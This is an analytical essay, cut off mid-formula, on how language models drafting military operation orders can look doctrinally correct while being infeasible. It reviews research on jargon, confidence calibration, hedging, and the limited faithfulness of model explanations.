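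## Doctrinal vocabulary and standard order formats

Staff officers have little freedom in how they write an operation order, even if they return to the full paragraphs Hammes wanted. Doctrine (a force's published principles, procedures and vocabulary) fixes the headings, their sequence and the meaning of many verbs. Language models easily reproduce these conventions, so an order can look right to a trained officer even when no unit could carry out the plan.

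### Why forces standardise orders

According to Tactical Notebook's *The Paradox of the Five Paragraph Order*, the American five-paragraph order dates to 1897, when Captain Eben Swift of the 5th US Cavalry published a five-part template in an essay about training officers at an imaginary outpost. Every leader from team leader up now briefs orders in this format, according to *OPORD*, a U.S. Army lesson plan for future company commanders.

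The situation paragraph describes the enemy and the friendly forces nearby. The mission paragraph states who will do what, when, where and why. The execution paragraph gives the commander's intent, the plan and a task for each unit. The sustainment paragraph covers supply and medical care. The command and signal paragraph states where the commander will be, who takes over if he is killed, and how units will communicate.

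A fixed sequence saves time because a tired company commander who receives an order at night can go straight to his own task. He can also spot omissions, such as an empty medical evacuation heading, and ask about them. According to *Combat Orders*, an appendix to an older Army manual, staffs can greatly shorten orders and speed up planning by leaving out anything their unit's standing procedures already cover.

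The format has had critics inside the Army. Major Edward Filiberti, in *The Standard Operations Order Format*, wanted to put the commander's intent first and add a separate paragraph on contingencies so that staffs would consider more of them. His second proposal points to a weakness in using the format as a checklist, because officers notice an empty heading more easily than a subject that has no heading.

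Forces also define the verbs they use for tasks. The Marine Corps Association's *Terminology and Graphics* discusses three that officers confuse. To *clear* an area is to remove the enemy from it and end organized resistance there. To *seize* an area is to clear it and take control of it. To *secure* a place is to gain possession of it, with or without force, and keep the enemy from destroying or retaking it, possibly without occupying it. Securing a village may therefore take far less time and fewer troops than seizing it. A defending unit needs much more effort to *destroy* an enemy force than to *defeat* it, according to tactics material from Boise State University (2014).

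A commander who writes "seize" can convey in one word what would otherwise take a paragraph, if his readers know the definition. *FM 1-02.1* lists the U.S. Army's approved terms, along with joint and NATO ones, and the Army updates an online version every month.

### Why models get the form right

Developers have plenty of examples of this form to train models on. The U.S. Air Force's *Five Paragraph Order Training Tool Guide* explains the format heading by heading and includes text from a declassified order from Iraq. Even *SMEAC*, a page in the handbook of the gaming group UNITAF, teaches the five headings. A model trained on such material can learn to pair "seize" with an objective and to introduce a purpose with "in order to".

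Whether a particular company can reach its objective by half past six depends on the road, the vehicles, the weather and the enemy, so it cannot be learned from old orders. Correct form used to be some evidence, though weak, that a plan was feasible, because an officer who used "seize" and "secure" properly had usually taken the same courses that taught him to calculate march times. Like polished prose, correct form loses most of its value as evidence once software can produce it.

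### An order that nobody could carry out

Consider this task from the execution paragraph of an invented Marine battalion's order:

> **B Company (main effort).** Depart ASSEMBLY AREA ELM at 0500 along ROUTE BLUE. Seize OBJECTIVE OAK not later than 0630 in order to allow A Company to cross the bridge to the east. On order, defend OBJECTIVE OAK.

"Main effort" means the unit whose task matters most to the plan at a given time, and "on order" means when the commander orders it. The author uses every term correctly and covers who, what, when, where and why.

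But OBJECTIVE OAK is a village 45 km away by road. Assume that the company drives at 25 km/h in the dark, that its 20 vehicles form a column 2 km long, and that clearing the village takes two hours. Then

finish time = start + (route length + column length) / speed + time to clear

which gives 0500 + 47/25 hours + 2 hours, or 0853. The last vehicle arrives at 0653, already 23 minutes after the deadline for having finished. Doubling the speed would leave only 34 minutes to clear the village.

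The order is impossible because of four quantities that are not in its text. The officer has to measure the route on a map and look up or estimate the speed, the length of the column and the time to clear. The order does not mention clearing, which is part of the definition of "seize".

A format check compares an order with the template and the list of approved terms. It would catch some errors and miss others:

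| Error | Caught by a format check? | What someone needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| No sustainment paragraph | Yes | The template |
| No purpose for B Company's task | Yes | The template |
| "Grab" in place of "seize" | Yes | The list of approved terms |
| "Secure" where the commander meant "seize" | No | Knowledge of what the commander wants |
| A phase line that division never drew | No | Division's order and map |
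| 45 km and a fight in 90 minutes | No | Distance, speed and time to clear |
| No plan in case the bridge is down | No | Someone who thinks to ask |

The timing error is easy to find once someone looks for it. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staffs, has an appendix of movement planning factors, and a capable model would probably calculate the travel time correctly if someone gave it the distance and asked. The danger is that nobody asks, because the paragraph looks finished. This order is wrong by more than two hours. The drafts at Fort Polk were off by thirty to sixty minutes, which an experienced planner could more easily miss by eye.

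### Technical words that add nothing

Psychologists have tested whether technical language makes an explanation more convincing even when it adds no relevant content. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people explanations of psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while the bad ones only restated it. Some versions also included an irrelevant remark, for example that brain scans implicated circuits in the frontal lobe.

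Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not do so for 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

This result has held up fairly well. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, tested 430 people online and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople, and several studies in which the extra length did not explain the effect. Their own classroom data fit this pattern less well. Over the years, 887 students rated explanations of a single finding, and the good explanation scored 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2 without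 the neuroscience and 0.28 with it.

Mathematics can have a similar effect. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two research abstracts, one of which had a meaningless equation added. They rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on a 100-point scale, a small effect given how much the ratings varied. People with degrees in humanities or social science gave it 6.6 extra points, while those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology gave it 1.3 fewer, which is close to no effect. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

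Jargon can also put readers off. According to *Don't dumb it down*, a study of communication about COVID-19, jargon normally makes messages to the public less persuasive, but the effect may be weaker in a crisis, when people are more motivated to understand what they are reading.

Readers also judge whether the wording suits its audience. In Zimmermann and Jucks (2018), *How Experts’ Use of Medical Technical Jargon*, 98 laypeople read posts by nutrition experts. Greek and Latin terms made the experts seem much more competent but less honest and less kind. Readers found the information slightly more credible when the wording matched the forum, with technical terms for doctors and everyday ones for the public. The evidence for this credibility effect is weak. The reported p-value of 0.04 seems to come from a one-sided test, and the two-sided value for F(1,95) = 3.10 is about 0.08.

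How these results apply to officers is unclear. The irrelevant neuroscience mainly impressed people who did not know the subject. Officers know what "seize" means, so in their own field they are more like Weisberg's experts. But staff officers constantly read outside their field, and an infantry major reading a paragraph on electronic warfare may be closer to a novice. Familiar doctrinal terms could also reassure officers by suggesting that the author has had the same training.

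### Wrong answers in an expert's style

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) varied several features of expert writing at once: the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of short explanations shown with a model's answers. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions with answers and explanations, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong.

For about 65% of the answers, participants said they based their rating on the explanation. In those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59). The gap across all ratings was larger, at 0.37 points, because people who relied on what they already knew trusted wrong answers much less than right ones.

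Participants gave higher trust ratings in nearly every field when an explanation included citations or statistics. In mathematics, equations raised ratings about as much. A neutral tone generally got higher ratings than flattery or sympathy, and a formal proof in a flattering tone got low ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations are most persuasive when they look like expert communication.

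The study's evidence is better for citations than for tone. The researchers tested 126 combinations of features, so if they spread the ratings evenly, each combination received about 65, only about 16 of them for right answers. A ranking based on so few ratings will be partly luck. Six of the ten combinations that best preserved trust in wrong answers had a neutral tone, but so did six of the ten that preserved it worst. Citations and statistics appeared in four of the best ten and none of the worst ten.

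The subject also mattered. Participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76) and in business, but much less in politics and history (3.71 against 5.00). On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more, by 0.20 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an explanation when they find the answer hard to verify.

An operation order already has a neutral tone and the kind of reasoning its readers expect, so a model that drafts one will write in an expert's style even if no one is trying to mislead. Still, the participants in Fan and colleagues' study were students and online workers who rated their trust in the answers but did not have to act on them. The researchers expect that trained professionals might respond differently.

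None of these experiments used military text or tested officers, so they cannot show how much correct doctrinal wording affects an officer's judgement. Researchers could test this by adapting Weisberg and colleagues' design. They could give officers feasible and infeasible orders, each in doctrinal and plain wording, and count how many infeasible orders the officers approve in each wording.

### Plans that avoid a choice

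A reader can catch the error in the invented order with arithmetic. Christopher Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, worries more about plans with no such error. Denzel is a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, where he and his colleagues used language models in real campaign planning.

Denzel argues that the hardest decisions in a campaign are about priority. A commander has to choose which objective matters most and which risks to accept, and more data cannot settle that choice. A model, however, readily produces plans with evenly weighted objectives and a complete list of tasks. Such a plan looks ready to brief before anyone has decided what to give up. He writes that he has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision.

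Suppose a plan has three objectives: keep the force ready to fight, train with an ally and prepare for disaster relief. Each has its own tasks and measures of progress, all written in correct doctrinal language. But all three depend on the same squadron of transport aircraft, and the plan includes no rule for which objective gets the aircraft when two need them on the same day. A format check would not catch this omission, and neither would a fact check, since every statement in the plan may be true.

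Doctrine can hide the problem. At US Forces Japan, the models kept producing tidy descriptions of the headquarters' role, but each failed in a different place, usually by putting one role above another. The planners eventually advised the commander to accept that the headquarters had three separate roles. They reached that conclusion by generating several versions and looking for where each failed, which is how Denzel thinks staffs should use these tools.

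His article is one planner's account and has no comparison group. Staffs also wrote balanced plans that left the main question unanswered long before they had language models. His claim that models make this easier is plausible, because a balanced plan used to take days to write, and planners had to think about the difficult parts as they worked. The claim applies less well to a company's orders, where someone higher up has usually set the priorities.

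The case for standard drafts is that formatting an order takes hours of skilled work but doesn't help win battles. If a model does it, the staff has more time to measure routes and argue about priorities. Denzel partly agrees, writing that AI "raises the floor" by making adequate products easier to produce, and that it greatly reduced the effort of drafting and revising plans.

Chapa and Cantu (2025) are more enthusiastic in *Human-Machine Planning*, which describes four planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College where a few student officers had a language model. These officers used it most in mission analysis, when they were still collecting ideas. Chapa and Cantu recommend prompt templates and fixed points in the process at which planners must compare their own work with the model's.

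That procedure could help expose a bad plan, provided the officers do their own analysis first. But the evidence comes from surveys and usage data. Chapa and Cantu do not report how much time the tool saved or whether the plans improved. They say most participants had little experience with such tools and struggled to get useful results.

Whether faster drafting helps therefore depends on how the staff uses the time it saves. B Company's planners will find the error if they save two hours on formatting and spend ten minutes of that checking the route, but they may miss it if their commander moves the briefing two hours earlier. Denzel thinks staffs should slow down at this point, but he also warns that the speed of these tools could leave them too little time for judgement.

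Chapa and Cantu also found that officers were more eager to use the model outside their own specialty. An artillery officer, for example, turned to it when the exercise made him a sustainment or information planner. He expected it to give him the basics of an unfamiliar field, which is a sensible use. But like Weisberg's novices, he was reading technical language in a subject where he was less able to tell a sound explanation from an empty one.

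## Stated confidence and hedging

An artillery officer who asks a language model about sustainment may have to judge the answer mostly by how sure it sounds. "The road will take 40 trucks an hour" encourages him to move on, while "I'm not sure, but the road may take 40 trucks an hour" might make him call an engineer. Models' hedging is only weakly related to whether they are wrong, so it is a poor guide to which answers he should check, though some recent models do much better when asked to give their confidence as a number.

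### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose an officer asks a model whether a bridge can carry the brigade's tanks. The model might assign an internal probability of 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no", then write "Yes, the bridge can carry them." This wording is its stated confidence. The officer reads it and puts the chance that the bridge will hold at 90%, which is the perceived confidence. His estimate is now 30 percentage points higher than the model's internal probability, and he usually has no way to see the difference.

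The internal probability can also be badly wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and a model tries to pick it out from 24. The model gave its choices an average probability of 0.97 but was right only 53% of the time. Its estimates were more realistic when the researchers separately asked it how likely each piece was to be the intended one.

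Models may contain better information about their own errors than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one internal signal that tracks accuracy well and another that governs stated confidence. The two are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction.

Readers lose still more of this information, as Steyvers and colleagues found in their study of answer length.

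### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

Here are invented results for 100 answers from a model that states a probability with each one:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy | Overconfidence |
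|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| **All** | **100** | **73** | **73%** | **10.5 points** |

The model's stated confidence averages 83.5%, but its answers are right 73% of the time. An officer who knew this table could correct for the gap by reading "95%" as "80%".

Good calibration alone would not be enough for him to know which answers to check. A model that attached "73%" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated here but would not help him find the 27 errors. He also needs the stated confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used for this, the answers in the table score about 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

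### Why models sound sure

Models are often well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

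Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models guess when unsure because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

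They propose stating a threshold t in the instructions and charging t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

score = p − (1−p)·t/(1−t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering. The 10/11 threshold for the bridge in the first section follows the same rule.

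Models also learn to sound confident from human ratings. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers automatically, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. It is unclear how much of the overconfidence comes from raters and how much from test scoring.

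Military formats probably add to the problem. Officers write orders without hedges, as in "B Company seizes OBJECTIVE OAK by 0630." A model that has learned this format will leave out hedges about a march time that it might have included in a conversation. This is a guess based on how models learn, and researchers would need to compare the two kinds of request to test it.

### How well recent models express doubt

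The best models do fairly well when asked for a probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models released up to early 2026 and asked them how likely each of their answers was to be right. It used the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time gives an expected score of 0.1875.

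Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. But five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer ones, scored 0.367. A model that claimed complete certainty on every question and got 37% of them wrong would get about the same score.

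One volunteer is weak evidence for comparing models with people. The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. The most accurate model was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.173 by stating 100% confidence in every answer, which is still better than the honest guesser's score. The questions, such as where a marble ends up after someone flips a mug with a hole in it, are also unlike staff work.

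Small models are a particular concern. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A unit that runs a small model on a laptop because it has no network connection could see a stated confidence of 95% for every march time, including the wrong ones.

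Most answers officers read will come from prompts that didn't ask for a probability. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (models anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

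The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. Their error rate rose from 39% on the complete questions to 52% on the incomplete ones they answered. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 6% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. A staff officer who asks "How long will the move take?" without naming the route could likewise get a confidently stated estimate for the wrong route.

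Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so a hedge is a reason to check an answer, but the lack of one is little reassurance that the answer is right.

The 75% figure needs some care. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements. Their two raters agreed only moderately until they reread the definitions and rescored the answers. The researchers also told the models to be concise and ran them with little or no reasoning, which may have discouraged hedging.

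### How readers respond to confident wording

Small changes in phrasing can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those beginning "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% of those beginning "I'm pretty confident it's", although the two phrases mean much the same. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so some of the gap between the last two may be chance.

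Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) extended this work beyond English in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, participants saw only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

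The researchers also had three models answer exam questions using phrases that expressed more or less certainty, and measured how often the strongly worded answers were wrong. Multiplying this error rate by the rate at which people relied on strong wording gave what they call overreliance risk:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
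| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual people were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. The extra hedging may therefore not protect Japanese readers, and a combined headquarters cannot assume that a translated hedge will discourage reliance as much as the original.

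The risk figures are rough projections because they combine people's choices about geography with models' errors on exam questions, and the participants never saw an answer they could have recognized as wrong. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. The reliance rates are more durable. Rathi and colleagues add that people rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", than on openly confident ones. Staff estimates are normally written in plain statements.

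### When hedges help

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people in the United States answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any source they liked. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional search engine that was wrong half the time. For two of these three groups, the researchers added a hedge to half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). They chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one.

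First-person hedges helped. Participants who saw them were right 73% of the time, against 64% for those who saw no hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges scored 68%, which was not reliably different from no hedging. People without AI scored 74%, partly because the AI search engine was wrong so often.

Random hedges probably helped partly because they prompted people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. An officer with no internet connection and ten minutes before a briefing may not be able to check.

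Hedges also made people reject some right answers. Kim and colleagues' figures for hedged and unhedged answers within each group fit the accuracy formula from the first section, because the questions had only two possible answers:

| Type of hedge | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Hedge raises accuracy if the model is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% | 74% of the time |
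| Impersonal | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% | 57% of the time |

If the model were right 90% of the time, a randomly placed first-person hedge would lower accuracy by about two points and an impersonal one by about nine. These figures are approximate because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. They suggest that adding hedges at random to a good model's answers would do harm, at least where rejecting a correct answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one.

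Hedging only the wrong answers works much better. In a second part of their study, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle game. People who saw only the model's original message accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the wrong moves only. With these changes, people accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

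But the researchers knew which moves were wrong, and a model in use lacks that information. When they placed the hedges according to the model's uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, people relied on the hedges but did not make better decisions. Random hedges may have worked better in Kim and colleagues' study because participants there could look up the answer, while people judging the puzzle had only the recorded exchange.

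Showing uncertainty can reduce checking. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, and marking it on relations within the answer made them search the web and click links less. Participants may have taken the display as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

First-person hedges also made Kim and colleagues' participants less willing to use the system, and a few thought it was hedging to avoid blame. Officers who come to see frequent hedges that way would probably start to skip them, as they might skip a general warning label on every page.

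### What "high confidence" means in an intelligence estimate

Intelligence analysts ran into similar problems with human wording. In 1951 an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. US agencies now use a common scale, which Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out:

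| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

These terms describe how likely an event is. Analysts use "high", "moderate" or "low confidence" to describe the quality of the information and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst might call an attack before Friday very likely but have only moderate confidence, because the judgement depends on one source. She might also have high confidence that the chance of an attack is roughly even. Under the directive, analysts should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

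When an analyst writes "we assess with high confidence", she is claiming that she and her colleagues have good information, usually from several sources, that they have considered other explanations, and that reviewers have challenged the result. The commander can ask her what the sources are, and her agency has to answer for the judgement if it turns out wrong.

A judgement expressed with "high confidence" can still be wrong. In October 2002 American agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and they were wrong. Investigators were able to work out why, and traced much of the biological weapons case to a single defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

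A model can write "we assess with high confidence" when nobody has done the analysis that the phrase implies. The phrase is common in published estimates, so a model is likely to produce it when asked for text in that style. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence without learning how often they are right when they do. That claim is too broad for the best models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, whose stated probabilities were informative. But even a well-calibrated "90%" doesn't show the commander how many sources support the judgement or whether anyone has questioned those sources.

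A stated confidence level can still be meaningful in model-written text. If the model summarizes an agency's estimate and copies the confidence level correctly, that level is still based on the agency's work. An analyst can also check the sources behind a model's draft and adopt its stated confidence level as her own judgement.

A staff could check the model's likelihood terms by logging each judgement it labels "very likely" and later noting whether the event happened. If 34 out of 40 did, the rate would be 85%, inside the directive's range. With so few cases, though, the true rate could easily be 11 points higher or lower, and the staff would have to start counting again whenever the supplier replaced the model.

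## Explanations that accompany an answer

A commander who wants more than a stated likelihood can ask the staff for their reasons. This also tests the work, because an officer who has done it can usually answer, while one who guessed tends to struggle. It is a much weaker test of a language model, which can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In experiments, none of which tested officers, a model's explanation made people more willing to accept right answers and, in most of the results, wrong ones too.

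### Why an explanation may not show how the model reached its answer

An explanation is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer. Suppose an officer asks which of two routes a convoy should take, and the model recommends ROUTE BLUE, with the explanation that it has fewer steep hills. The officer asks again with the routes listed in the opposite order, and the model recommends ROUTE RED, with the explanation that it has fewer bridges. If the recommendation keeps changing with the order over many repetitions, the order is influencing the answer, although neither explanation mentions it.

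When a model gives its recommendation before its reasons, the written reasons cannot have contributed to the recommendation. After writing "Take ROUTE BLUE because", the model continues with text that is likely to follow those words, and it has learned from a great many plausible justifications written by people. If it then cites the hills, they may still have influenced the recommendation through the model's internal calculations, but the sentence about them doesn't prove that they did.

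Some newer models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This reasoning trace can affect the answer because it comes first, but it may leave out other influences. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite several papers which found that models' answers do not always follow from their traces, and that a correct trace is only loosely related to a correct answer. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the trace. An officer may therefore be reading a summary of an already incomplete account.

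A model will also justify an answer that someone else chose. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) obtained explanations for both right and wrong answers to the same questions by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct. These explanations were similar in kind to what it wrote when they simply asked the question.

A faithful explanation, one that accurately describes how the model reached its answer, can still contain a mistake, such as an assumed convoy speed of 50 km/h at night. An explanation can also give sound reasons that had no influence on the answer. An officer who can measure the route of B Company's march and redo the sum doesn't need a faithful explanation to check the answer. He does need one if he can't check the figure and takes the statement "this allows for darkness" as evidence that the calculation did. He also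 needs one to predict whether the model will repeat a mistake, because correcting a reason that never affected the answer may not improve the next one.

### Explanations from earlier AI systems

Before language models, most research on AI explanations concerned systems that made one kind of prediction, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. Researchers developed ways to show how much each piece of input had moved the prediction. One widely used method, SHAP, divides a prediction into parts that add up exactly:

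prediction = base value + contribution of factor 1 + contribution of factor 2 + …

In an invented example, a system predicts that a brigade will use 47,000 litres of fuel tomorrow. It starts from a base value of 40,000 litres, adds 6,000 for hills and 3,000 for cold weather, and subtracts 2,000 for the short distance. These numbers come from the system's own calculations and have to sum to its prediction, whereas a language model's paragraph of reasons has no such constraint. But the numbers only show what moved the prediction. If someone loaded the weather for the wrong month, the 3,000 litres for cold would still look reasonable.

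Researchers hoped that people would use such explanations to notice when a system was wrong, but the results were mostly disappointing. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues studied how explanations affect the joint performance of a person and an AI system. According to Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), that study found that people accepted more of the system's wrong recommendations and the team did no better. Marusich and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis which found that adding explanations often did not improve on showing the prediction alone.

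Kim and colleagues note that people may over-trust an answer that comes with an explanation because they don't read the explanation closely, trust the system simply for offering one, or lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with it. All three could easily be true of a staff officer with a briefing in twenty minutes.

### Explained and unexplained answers to the same questions

The best evidence on language models comes from Kim and colleagues, who recruited 308 people in the United States to answer yes-or-no and two-choice questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Each person answered eight questions from a set of 12. Theta's answers were either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once.

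The researchers made the unexplained versions by deleting the explanation and keeping the one-sentence answer. Participants could click on any links but were asked not to search the internet. They did not know that Theta was wrong half the time. Unlike the participants in the Army laboratory's study, they never learned whether an answer was right.

These are the results for answers without sources:

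| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Rating of the justification when Theta was right (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 |
| Rating of the justification when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta was right | 71.4% | 28.2% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% |

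Participants thought the explanations for wrong answers were as good as those for right answers. They also felt more confident in their own final answers after reading an explanation, whether Theta was right or wrong.

The drop in follow-up questions may matter most in a headquarters. A commander who sees only "B Company can reach the village by 0630" might ask how far it is. If the slide adds that the road is paved and the company has trained for night driving, he may feel that someone has already dealt with the question, although neither fact gives the distance.

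Kim and colleagues deliberately chose misleading questions. They wrote 32 from two children's books of surprising facts, tested them on 50 people who had no help, and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. One asks whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and the correct answer is no. The wrong answer was usually the one people already found plausible, which explains why, in the table's first two rows, they agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong.

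The difficulty of the questions limits how far the results apply to officers. When 78% of people accept a wrong answer without an explanation, there is little room for an explanation to raise the figure. Officers who would normally doubt a wrong march time would accept it less often to begin with, so a persuasive explanation could change more minds. It could also change fewer, because officers know more about march times than most people know about South America's population. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using difficult questions may limit how far their findings generalize.

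### When the explanation contradicts the answer

For three of the 12 questions, the explanation of the wrong answer contradicted itself. Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. In another case it answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then put skin at 64% and lungs at 83%.

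People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted them and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the contradictions arose by accident in particular questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed. When wrong answers came without any explanation, people accepted about 73% of them, averaging the versions with and without sources. A visible contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect without making people much more suspicious than they were when they saw no explanation.

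These explanations were under 180 words and required no special knowledge. Kim and colleagues warn that contradictions may have little or no effect in longer or more technical text. In an operation order, fuel consumption might be in the sustainment paragraph and the distance in an annex 20 pages later, and a different officer may read each.

Asking for more explanation may not help either. In a smaller study before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer three questions each using the real ChatGPT. Its first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. They then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step". Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that an officer who keeps asking a model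 to elaborate may become more confident in an answer that is no more likely to be right.

### When explanations do more harm than good

The accuracy formula from the first section gives a way to weigh the two effects. Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points (Δa) and of wrong answers by 4.6 points (Δb). They therefore improve accuracy when the share of right answers, p, satisfies

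p > Δb / (Δa + Δb) = 4.6 / 15.6 ≈ 0.29

A model meets this threshold if it is right more than about 29% of the time, as any model worth using should be. If accuracy were the only consideration, staffs should therefore want explanations.

As with the bridge in the first section, though, the two kinds of mistake may not cost the same. Let G be the gain from accepting a right answer instead of rejecting it, and L the loss from accepting a wrong one instead of rejecting it. Explanations do net harm when

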